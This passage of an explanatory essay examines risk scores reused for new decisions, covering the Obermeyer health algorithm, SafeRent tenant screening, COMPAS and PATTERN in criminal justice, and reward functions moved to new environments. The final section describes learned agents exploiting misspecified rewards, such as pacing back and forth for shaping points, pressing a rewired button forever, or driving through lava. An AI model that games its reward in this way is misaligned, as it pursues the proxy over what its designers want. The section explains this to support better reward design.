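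Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest practical barriers such as transport, child care and inflexible jobs, along with mistrust and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Black patients also had lower spending on surgery and specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

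Comparing only average scores and enrolment by race would have missed this. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with 1.90 chronic conditions on average against 1.20. Their extra illness raised their costs, but their poorer access to care partly offset the increase. As a result, their average score was only slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). They also made up 19.2% of the programme but only 11.9% of the sample, so on these two measures the algorithm appeared to favour them.

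The team ran a simulation to measure how the gap affected the programme. Wherever a White patient just above the threshold was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps rely on health records from the year the algorithm was meant to predict, so 46.5% indicates the size of the gap, and a real predictor would probably produce a lower share.

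Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from the 18.3% expected if it had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three models in the same way, again without race, changing only the label, which is the recorded outcome a model learns to predict. They trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

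| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The new group accounted for about a quarter less spending, so the new score was worse at finding expensive patients.

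The manufacturer independently repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the same inputs and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess to 7,758 conditions.

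This is the source of the paper's well-known 84% reduction in bias, which refers to the drop in excess chronic conditions at equal scores in the manufacturer's data. The paper doesn't report how many more Black patients the new version would have enrolled, or whether anyone's health improved. The new label still included cost.

### Reuse or a poor first choice

Hospitals may not have used this algorithm outside its intended purpose. The manufacturer sold it for care management and hospitals used it for that, so a buyer who checked the intended use would have found nothing wrong. On this view, the developers chose a poor label for it to predict.

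Forecasting what patients will cost is an insurer's problem, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier abstract on the same research, attributes the bias to the objective function rather than the data or the prediction method. Cost is the right thing for an insurer to predict, and the algorithm predicted it well. The bias appeared when hospitals used predicted cost as a measure of who needs care, reusing the insurer's objective even if the software was new.

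Both descriptions seem fair, and both call for the same work. Someone has to state the target, find a measure of it that doesn't depend on the proxy, compare that measure across groups at equal scores, and change the label if the groups differ. Rewriting the statement of intended use would not have changed any patient's score. An organisation that revalidates a score only when it finds a new use for it would not have caught this problem.

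Cost was a defensible choice, since one purpose of care management is to save money. But these programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so even a manager who cared only about the budget might do better to predict avoidable costs.

### Credit history and housing vouchers

The same question arises in renting. SafeRent Solutions, an American company, scores rental applicants from 200 to 800 and tells the landlord whether to accept them, based on a cut-off the landlord sets. Credit history is one of the inputs. Most credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years, but a landlord wants to know whether the tenant will pay the rent and look after the property.

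The two differ more for tenants with housing vouchers, a public subsidy paid directly to the landlord. The *Amended Complaint* (2022) in a lawsuit against SafeRent states that vouchers cover an average of over 73% of the rent in Massachusetts. In 2021, housing authorities there paid landlords an average of $1,159 a month per voucher, and tenants spent $423 on rent and utilities. A voucher also covers more of the rent if the tenant's income falls.

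Suppose the rent is $1,500 and an applicant has a 10% chance of missing a month's payment. The landlord's expected loss is $150 a month. If a voucher covers 73% of the rent, the expected loss falls to about $40. A score that leaves out the voucher could predict missed payments perfectly and still overstate this loss nearly fourfold.

In 2021 a management company turned down Mary Louis, a Black woman whose voucher covered about 69% of her rent, because of her SafeRent score. Bedayn (2024), in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*, reports that she appealed with references from two landlords showing that she had paid rent early or on time for 16 years. The company replied that it did not accept appeals. Her references were far more direct evidence of whether she would pay rent than her credit history.

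Louis, another applicant and a local non-profit organisation sued in 2022. They alleged that the score ignored vouchers and relied heavily on debts unrelated to renting. They also alleged that it disproportionately shut out Black and Hispanic applicants. In October 2021, the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. To show that people treat rent differently from other debts, the plaintiffs cited a Federal Reserve survey. Among respondents who expected to put off paying at least one bill, 45% would skip a credit-card payment, but only 23% would skip their rent or mortgage.

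In its reply, SafeRent Solutions (2023) denied that the score ignored vouchers. It argued that voucher holders still owe part of the rent and that federal housing guidance lets landlords reject applicants for poor credit. The government, which had filed its own statement in the case, responded that the guidance covers a different housing programme. SafeRent also objected that the plaintiffs had no figures on how often landlords turned away Black or Hispanic voucher holders.

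The credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, cites a 2013 study by the credit bureau Experian in its *Memorandum in Support of Defendant SafeRent Solutions, LLC's Motion to Dismiss* (2023). In that study, rental applicants with credit scores from 501 to 699 were seven times as likely to default on a lease as those with scores of 700 or more. Experian sells credit data, but the result is plausible and suggests that credit history predicts something about tenants. As CDIA describes it, though, the study covers rental applicants in general. It doesn't show whether the same relation holds for people whose rent comes mostly from a housing authority, or how much their landlords lose when they default.

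No court ruled on the merits of the case. Judge Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) let the housing-discrimination claims proceed and dismissed the consumer-protection claims, but a judge at that stage has to take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The parties then settled for up to $2.275 million. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) specifies that the settlement is not an admission of liability. SafeRent maintained that its scores were lawful, and *Rental Applicants Reach $2.28M Settlement Agreement for Discriminatory AI-Powered Screening Tool* (Wharry, 2024) reports its statement that fighting the case would divert time and resources from its business.

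The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) requires SafeRent to change its practices for five years. A landlord must certify that an applicant isn't using a voucher before SafeRent provides one of its standard scores. For voucher holders, SafeRent can't provide a tenant-screening score, or a recommendation based on one, unless an independent organisation has found the score valid for them. The agreement names the National Fair Housing Alliance but allows the parties to agree on another organisation. This amounts to a revalidation requirement, although it is one company's promise and not a general legal duty.

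The settlement still lets SafeRent pass on an ordinary credit score from another company, as long as it names the source. Landlords can therefore still judge voucher holders by a number designed to predict loan repayment, which is further from what landlords want to know than the score the settlement restricts.

### Every measure is a proxy

One might object that this replaces one proxy with another, since a count of chronic conditions isn't health either. A condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, and people with poor access to care see doctors less often. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "there is no single, precise way to measure" health. If we can measure a target only through proxies, it may seem meaningless to complain that a score misses it.

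Every measure has errors, but some have smaller errors than others. In the model of cost and need, suppose doctors diagnosed all of the well-served group's illness and 90% of the underserved group's. A score that predicted diagnoses would still be biased, but underserved patients would be 11% sicker than well-served patients with the same score, instead of twice as sick.

The direction of an error is often predictable too. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the real gap in health at the 97th percentile is larger than 26.3%, so correcting the error would strengthen the paper's conclusion. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, and they agreed with the count of conditions. This agreement is much better evidence about health than cost alone, though it isn't conclusive, because patients who rarely visit a doctor will have fewer tests as well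 as fewer diagnoses.

The objection is reasonable when it concerns which target to choose. The score works for an insurer that wants to forecast its spending, but a hospital might care most about preventing emergency admissions or treating the sickest people first. Obermeyer and colleagues think any of their three labels could be justified as a measure of who would benefit from the programme, even though the choice of label greatly affects the racial make-up of the highest-risk group.

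Landlords can measure outcomes more easily than hospitals can, because their accounts record whether each tenant's rent was paid. Someone validating a screening score for voucher holders could compare those records with the tenants' scores. But the accounts cover only people whom landlords accepted, so a proper test would have to include some tenants accepted despite scoring below the cut-off.

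## A prediction built for one decision used for another

Even when a score gives accurate probabilities of the right outcome for the kind of people it was validated on, its users still have to decide what to do about each prediction. A 50% chance that a man will commit another crime could be a good reason to offer him a place on a treatment course but a bad reason to lock him up, because the two decisions differ in how much harm a mistake does. The probability doesn't measure that harm.

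### The threshold rule

Anyone who acts on a prediction can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm means acting on someone who would not have had the outcome, and a miss means failing to act on someone who goes on to have it. Call their costs $F$ and $M$, and let $p$ be the probability of the outcome. Acting costs $(1-p)F$ on average, because it is a mistake only if the outcome would not have happened. Doing nothing costs $pM$. Acting is therefore better when

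$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The general principle, for any number of options, is to choose the one with the lowest expected cost (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

Suppose that wasting a treatment place is a loss of 1 unit, and leaving someone untreated who then reoffends is a loss of 4. For detention, suppose that locking up someone who would not have reoffended is a loss of 9, and releasing someone who reoffends is a loss of 1. The last two columns are for a person with a 50% risk of reoffending.

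| Decision | False alarm | Miss | Threshold | Cost of acting | Cost of not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment place | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Detention | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The same person should get the treatment place and stay out of detention. The weights given to each mistake here are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones in ways that data on reoffending can't settle. For example, someone who thought both mistakes about detention were equally bad would detain anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%.

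The rule also works in reverse, so a cut-off implies how much worse one error is than the other. The common 10% cut-off for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, makes sense only if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation. An institution that adopts a score's cut-off therefore also adopts someone else's judgement of how bad each error is. Quoting the score's accuracy doesn't avoid the problem, because, as *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out, judging a model by accuracy assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad.

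*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that users can adapt a well-calibrated score to new costs just by moving the threshold. But a score can serve a single decision well even if it is calibrated only near that decision's threshold, because everyone else falls clearly on one side or the other. For example, a score might be accurate around 20% but assign a 95% risk to people of whom only 70% reoffend. The treatment service, with its threshold at 20%, would not notice the error because it should treat these people either way. A court that detained everyone above 90% would lock up people whose real risk is far below its threshold. Someone therefore has to check calibration at the new threshold before moving to it.

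### Old outcomes and new actions

The original decision affected the outcomes in a score's training data. Suppose a probation service gives intensive help to its riskiest clients, and 40% of them reoffend, whereas 55% would have without it. A score trained on these records will give the next such client a risk of 40%. That figure is right for a probation service that plans to give the same help, but too low for a judge who wants to know the client's risk without help. It also doesn't estimate his risk after two years in prison.

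The threshold rule also assumes that acting prevents the outcome altogether. Most actions only make it less likely, so the size of the reduction matters more than the original risk. If a course would lower one person's risk from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 15%, the second person should get the only remaining place, even though the first has twice the risk.

In corrections, high-risk people do seem to benefit more from some interventions. Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, cites a meta-analysis in which correctional programmes reduced reoffending by 19% among high-risk offenders and increased it by 4% among low-risk ones. The usual explanation is that intensive programmes expose low-risk people to the attitudes of high-risk ones and disrupt the jobs and relationships that kept them out of trouble. A high score is therefore a fair reason to offer someone an intensive programme. It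 doesn't follow that the same person would benefit from prison, or that the public would be safer after their release. Collins also cites research suggesting that imprisonment can itself cause crime.

A score can still work when it is moved to a new decision. Transplant programmes successfully adopted MELD, a liver-disease score developed for a different decision, to rank patients waiting for a liver. The ventilator plans that used SOFA were less successful. American courts also took scores from the prison and probation services and began using them to help decide sentences.

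### COMPAS and the LSI-R

Illinois began using statistics to help decide whom to parole in the 1920s, and parole boards got newer scores in the 1970s. In the 1990s, developers released longer questionnaires to help officials manage people already serving a sentence. Two of the most popular are the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), from 1995, and Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS), from 1998.

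Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Its risk report scores misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending on scales from one to ten. These scores are not probabilities, so a judge can't compare them with a probability threshold without knowing how often people at each level reoffend.

The LSI-R has a similar purpose. Its manual, as quoted in Justice Dickson's opinion in *Malenchik v. State* (Indiana Supreme Court, 2010), states that the LSI-R was never "designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". The court still let judges use the results to decide how an offender should serve a sentence, but not to determine its length or as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance.

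### State v. Loomis

The best-known ruling on such scores came from Wisconsin, in the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His COMPAS scores were high on all three risk measures. The report containing them included a warning that they were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

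Loomis appealed, arguing that the score violated his right to due process. A psychologist testifying for him said that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the court didn't know which population COMPAS compared him with. Justice Bradley's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence. It lets judges consider COMPAS when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, or set the conditions of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence.

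Bradley called risk scores "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because sentencing has purposes that a forecast can't serve. A judge deciding what punishment an offender deserves needs to know what the offender did, not how likely he is to reoffend.

The court also required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry a written notice of these limits, with five cautions:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
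- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders rather than particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

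The caution about groups applies to every risk score, including those that doctors use. Only the last caution concerns using a score for a different decision, and it includes no guidance on what the judge should do about that. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 3* warns that judges may become inured to long disclaimers at the top of every report. It recommends using a score only at the stage of a case for which its developers intended it.

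The uses of the score that the ruling allows and forbids are also hard to separate. If a judge decides that an offender eligible for probation can't live safely in the community, the judge sends him to prison. A score that influences the finding about safety therefore also influences the decision to imprison. Bradley answered that the score had not decided the matter in this case. At a later hearing, the trial judge had said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same". Nobody can check such an assurance, especially when a judge is defending his own sentence.

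Two justices agreed with the result but had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson objected that the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, even though the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

Northpointe accepted wider uses of COMPAS than the tool's original purpose would suggest. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the company, by then called equivant, welcomed the ruling and announced that the state could continue to use COMPAS to help judges with sentencing. Collins, however, reports that one of the tool's creators had testified that he wanted it kept out of the courts. A developer's stated purpose for a product offers little protection if the developer is willing to sell it for other uses.

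### Collins's off-label argument

Collins, a law professor, calls the use of these scores at sentencing "off-label". Her argument has six premises.

1. Developers built the tools to help officials carry out a punishment after a judge had set it, and warned against using them to set it.
2. The length of a sentence and the choice between prison and probation both determine how severe the punishment is. A judge who consults a score about either one goes against the warning.
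3. A high score has a different consequence in court. Correctional staff are supposed to respond with more treatment, to lower the risk, whereas a judge can respond by removing the person from society.
4. Mistakes do more harm in court. An official misled by a high score may impose needless conditions but can't change the sentence, while a judge may imprison someone who would never have reoffended. Developers also tend to make the tools err towards high scores, because a supposedly low-risk person who reoffends attracts more attention.
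5. Most tools predict any new offence, and some predict any new arrest. A "high-risk" offender may therefore be likely to commit only petty theft, which isn't the kind of danger that justifies prison.
6. Many tools count facts such as sex, education and employment, and most ignore the crime itself. Such facts can help an official choose a suitable course, but a judge who increases a sentence because of them punishes people for who they are.

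She concludes that the scores could put more people in prison, and for unfair reasons, although supporters promise they will reduce imprisonment. She notes that medicines used off-label often help patients, and she doesn't claim that off-label use is always wrong.

The argument about severity seems right, since few people would regard prison and probation as equally harsh. The argument about mistakes is the threshold rule stated in words. A false alarm does far more harm in court than in a probation office, so judges need a much higher threshold, and the old categories of low, medium and high risk don't provide one. The objection about petty crime only partly applies to COMPAS, because it scores violent reoffending separately.

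The objection to counting sex or schooling is about justice, so it would still apply to a tool built specifically for sentencing. Collins says that every use of predictive tools at sentencing is off-label, but she acknowledges in a footnote that Virginia designed its tool for judges. Her premises about who gets punished and for what still apply in Virginia, but her premises about intended use don't.

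### The case for scores at sentencing

Defenders reply that judges have always made these predictions. In *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), the US Supreme Court observed that any sentencing authority must predict a convicted person's probable conduct. *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), also starts from the fact that judges have to consider the risk an offender poses. Indiana's statutes allow judges to consider whether someone is likely to respond well to probation. If a judge will guess anyway, a tested score may be better than a hunch, which could draw on a defendant's race or poverty without anyone knowing.

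Influential legal organizations have supported this view. The Conference of Chief Justices backed sentencing based on research evidence in 2007, and the National Center for State Courts published guidance on using the scores. In 2017 the American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, included risk assessment in its revised sentencing code. Collins counts more than twenty American jurisdictions that used risk assessment in sentencing.

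The Institute's code directs each state's sentencing commission to develop its own instruments, which would partly answer the complaint that judges borrow tools made for someone else. It calls for commissions to identify unusually low-risk offenders who would otherwise go to prison, so that judges can give them shorter or community sentences. It also permits longer sentences for high-risk offenders, although the drafters wrote that they did not mean to encourage them.

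It is uncertain how much better the scores are than human judgement. Supporters cite research in which statistical methods beat professionals' intuition. Collins cites a 2018 study at Dartmouth College in which people answering an online survey predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. The study suggests that the advantage can be small, although answering a survey differs from presiding over a hearing. Even a large advantage would improve only the estimate of $p$, and judges would still need to justify the threshold.

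One compromise is to use scores only to make sentences lighter. People wrongly scored as high-risk would then get the sentence they would have received anyway, not a longer one. Collins rejects this too, because the people who benefit would often be those with better schooling, steadier jobs and fewer encounters with the police. This unfairness is real, but a state that took her advice would keep some people in prison who could safely have left.

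### Whether the scores changed sentences

In another Wisconsin case that Collins describes, a score did affect the outcome. Paul Zilly pleaded guilty to stealing a lawnmower, and the prosecutor recommended a year in jail followed by supervision. COMPAS rated him a high risk for violence. The judge called the result "about as bad as it could be", rejected the plea deal and imposed two years in prison. After Zilly appealed, the court reduced the term to eighteen months. The judge said that without the score he would probably have given eighteen months originally, six months less than he did.

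Collins also cites an informal experiment on 83 law students and a study by Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, both of which suggested that seeing a score influences people's decisions. Together with the Zilly case, they show that a score can lengthen a sentence, but not how often this happens. Virginia's figures give some idea of how often judges follow a score that favours leniency. In the 2014 financial year, the state's tool recommended an alternative to prison for 47.5% of the nonviolent offenders it assessed, and judges followed almost 38% of those recommendations, which is about 18% of everyone assessed. Some of these offenders might have avoided prison without the tool, so its effect was probably smaller.

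### PATTERN and the pandemic

In March 2020, a score for managing prisoners, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), became a test for who could leave prison during an epidemic. PATTERN came out of the First Step Act, a 2018 federal law meant to reduce both reoffending and the prison population. Under the law, as Stimson (2020) describes it in *The First Step Act’s Risk and Needs Assessment Program*, prison staff assess each prisoner's risk of reoffending after release, assign him to suitable programmes and reassess him at least once a year. Eligible prisoners earn time credits by taking part, and those with enough credits and a low enough risk can serve the end of their sentence at home or in a halfway house.

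On 26 March 2020, Attorney General William Barr told the federal Bureau of Prisons to move some vulnerable prisoners to home confinement. The Marshall Project's *How Bill Barr’s COVID-19 Prisoner Release Plan Could Favor White People* reports that his memo gave priority only to those in PATTERN's lowest category, minimum risk. It excluded anyone convicted of a violent or sexual offence. Barr reasoned that some prisoners who were unlikely to reoffend might be safer at home, and that the government had a duty to protect the public as well as prisoners and staff.

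The Act already linked risk scores to home confinement, so using PATTERN to help decide whom to send home was not entirely new. The officials also needed a quick and consistent way to sort well over 100,000 people. Stimson, who works at the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the Justice Department's development of the tool prudent and noted that it built on an earlier score that had performed well. But he expected it to take years to find out whether PATTERN was effective. According to The Marshall Project, nobody had fully tested or independently reviewed the tool before Barr put it to this use.

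Partnership on AI's *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* makes the critics' case that PATTERN was not designed to predict what prisoners would do if they went home earlier in their sentences, or in the economic conditions of a pandemic. Its predictions were based on outcomes recorded under an old decision. They probably overstate the danger, at least while people are confined at home, because the First Step Act's rules for home confinement include round-the-clock electronic monitoring and few permitted reasons to go out. The economic disruption might have made them understate it.

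Partnership on AI also objected that a prisoner with a minimum score for violence could lose priority because of his score for general reoffending, which covers many minor offences. And PATTERN did not measure health. A young prisoner with diabetes or lung disease and several petty convictions would not get priority, however dangerous the virus was to him.

The threshold rule shows why health matters even if the predictions are perfect. Here the action is keeping someone in prison. The pandemic added a cost to it, $H$, which a prisoner bore whether or not he would have reoffended. Keeping him in then costs $(1-p)F + H$ on average, so it is justified only when

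$$p > \frac{F+H}{F+M}$$

With $F = 1$ and $M = 4$, the threshold is 20% in normal times. If the risk of infection adds a harm of 1, the threshold rises to 40%. For a prisoner with lung disease, it might add 2, which raises the threshold to 60%. A prisoner with a 30% risk should therefore stay in prison in normal times and go home during the epidemic, although he is no less likely to reoffend. Barr's memo listed several factors besides risk, but a cut-off at minimum risk prevents staff from making this adjustment.

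The cut-off also affected racial groups very differently. In an internal Justice Department assessment from 2019, only 7% of Black men in federal prisons qualified as minimum risk, against 30% of white men. A strict cut-off would therefore leave a larger share of Black men in prison, which had become more harmful because it now carried a risk of serious illness. These figures don't show that the predictions were less accurate for Black men.

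Meanwhile, the Bureau made the cut-off stricter. The news organisation ProPublica obtained an unpublished draft policy under which a man needed a violence score of 6 or less to count as minimum risk. The Justice Department's published chart from 2019 had set the limit at 21. Blayne Davis, a prisoner convicted of fraud, scored one point above the new limit. A Bureau spokesman confirmed the change and said that the 2019 report was interim and the department had always planned to update it.

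Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told ProPublica, "If you change the cut points, you've effectively changed the instrument." The predictions were the same, but the new limit implied a different view of the harms involved, and nobody had announced or defended that view. If the purpose was to protect vulnerable prisoners, the epidemic was a reason to relax the limit.

By 21 May 2020, the Bureau had moved about 3,050 people to home confinement, or 1.8% of those under its supervision. About 20% had counted as minimum risk under the 2019 limits. PATTERN can't account for the whole difference, since the memo also excluded people because of their offences and told staff to consider factors such as gang activity and whether a prisoner had somewhere safe to go. On 19 May, a federal judge had accused officials at the Elkton prison in Ohio, where there had been a deadly outbreak,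 of moving too slowly, and ordered them to consider prisoners in PATTERN's low-risk category as well. The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to halt the order.

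## Reward functions and reward models moved to new environments and tasks

A prison official who doubts a risk score can consider other facts about the prisoner, but a robot trained to maximise a reward function, or a language model trained on a reward model's scores, has only the reward to guide it. Moving such a function to a new setting is risky even if it worked perfectly in the old one, because many reward functions produce the same good behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. Engineers can't tell from the good behaviour alone which of these functions they have.

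### Two rewards that agree until the buttons change

Suppose a robot starts on the left square of a two-square corridor, and its goal is the right square. Pressing its right button takes it to the goal, which ends the task, while pressing its left button leaves it where it is. One engineer gives the robot a point for reaching the goal, and another gives it a point for pressing right. Points are worth slightly less the later they come, so under either reward the robot learns to press right immediately, and someone watching could not tell which reward it had.

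A technician then rewires the buttons so that left leads to the goal and right does nothing. A robot retrained with a point for reaching the goal learns to press left, while one retrained with a point for pressing right learns to keep pressing right, which earns a point each time but never gets it to the goal.

This problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes an expert and infers a reward function that would explain the expert's choices. More demonstrations in the original corridor would not distinguish the two rewards, but one in the rewired corridor would. Earlier researchers had noticed that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains why with a general framework.

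### Changes to a reward that do no harm

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. A robot that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may take a very long time to find it, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of addition that never changes which behaviour is best:

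$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and lands in state $s'$. The original reward is $r$. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1.

The additions cancel over time. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second adds $\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)$, which is discounted to $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$ because it comes one step later, so the two $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel. In the long run only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This shifts the total reward of every plan that begins in the same state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which plan is best.

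If an engineer rewards a robot for approaching the goal but doesn't penalize it for moving away, the added reward doesn't come from a potential function, and the robot may earn more by walking back and forth than by arriving. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to additions of this kind.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is safe too, but any other change may make the wrong behaviour best unless the engineer knows more about the environment. The theorem concerns only the best possible behaviour, so a robot that learns imperfectly may behave differently under the original and changed rewards.

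### How a learned reward absorbs its old environment

Potential-based shaping would be safe even in the rewired corridor if the added reward depends on where the robot actually lands. But many learned reward functions take only the state and action as inputs, so they can reproduce a shaped reward only by building in the old environment's dynamics, the rules for where each action leads.

If the goal has a potential of 0 and the left square has a potential of −10, with a discount factor of 0.9 and one point for reaching the goal, then moving from the left square to the goal earns 1 + 0 + 10 = 11. Staying on the left square earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

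| Corridor and reward | Pressing right earns | Pressing left earns | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corridor | 11 | 1 | Press right |
| Rewired, reward depends on where the robot lands | 1 | 11 | Press left |
| Rewired, reward depends on the button pressed | 11 | 1 | Press right for ever |

A reward that depends on the button pressed fits the original corridor perfectly. After the rewiring, it still gives 11 points for a button press that no longer produces the same move.

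Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a shaped reward inferred from an expert's behaviour can fail in a new environment. Their algorithm, AIRL, trains one network to tell the expert's behaviour from the robot's, and trains the robot to make this harder. In its unrestricted form, AIRL learns a reward that reflects how good each action was for the expert in the old environment. This reward encourages the robot to copy the expert's actions even when they no longer work.

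Their remedy is to make the reward depend only on the state. They proved that a state-only reward that explains the best behaviour in one environment will equal the true reward, apart from a constant, and will therefore work under any dynamics. The proof assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state, that the expert behaves optimally, and that the environment's states are sufficiently connected. They also proved that no other kind of learned reward works under all dynamics. The first assumption excludes some ordinary goals, such as saving fuel, where the reward usually depends on what a robot does as well as where it is.

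In one of Fu and colleagues' simulated tests, a wall in a maze forced the robot to go around on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal. The other methods learned rewards for following the old path, which the wall now blocked.

In a harder test, they trained a four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Retraining with the state-only reward produced a robot that turned to face forwards and crawled on its remaining legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with −58.8 for a robot that kept the original way of running and 315.5 for one retrained with the true reward. The learned reward therefore transferred only part of what the designers wanted.

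A reward that transfers better to new environments can perform worse in the original one. On a standard running task with no change of environment, the state-only version scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the version that could also use actions. Developers who don't plan to use a reward in other environments may reasonably choose the version that transfers less well.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

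Engineers who write reward functions by hand can't anticipate every environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass and never thinks about lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that optimizes the function as written may drive straight through lava.

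They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wanted in the environment she had in mind. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}\right]\right)$$

Alice wrote the weights $\tilde{w}$ for the environment $\tilde{M}$, and the weights $w^*$ express what she really wants. A route $\xi$ has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The expression in square brackets is the value, under $w^*$, of the route that her written reward produces. A larger $\beta$ means that she is better at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes's rule to infer the probable values of $w^*$ from $\tilde{w}$.

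Suppose Alice either doesn't mind lava or would count each square of it as a loss of 100. Her test environment has no lava, so a given route has the same value to her in both cases. She is therefore equally likely to write the same reward in both cases, and the lack of a lava penalty in it gives the robot no evidence about whether she minds lava.

The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose it loses 1 point for each step, the shortest route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes nine steps.

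| Route | Value if lava is harmless | Value if lava costs 100 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −5 | −105 | −105 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, so it takes the detour. In their simulated tests, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps included 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design avoided lava better than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the robots had no sensor designed to detect it. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

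The same caution also makes the robot avoid unexpected things that would be good. If Alice had never thought about gold, her robot would avoid a pot of it. The paper suggests that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that designers' mistakes are unsystematic. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not be one the designer could have written, as long as the program can start with a range of possible rewards and update their probabilities. But if that range contains nothing close to what the designer wants, the method can't find it.

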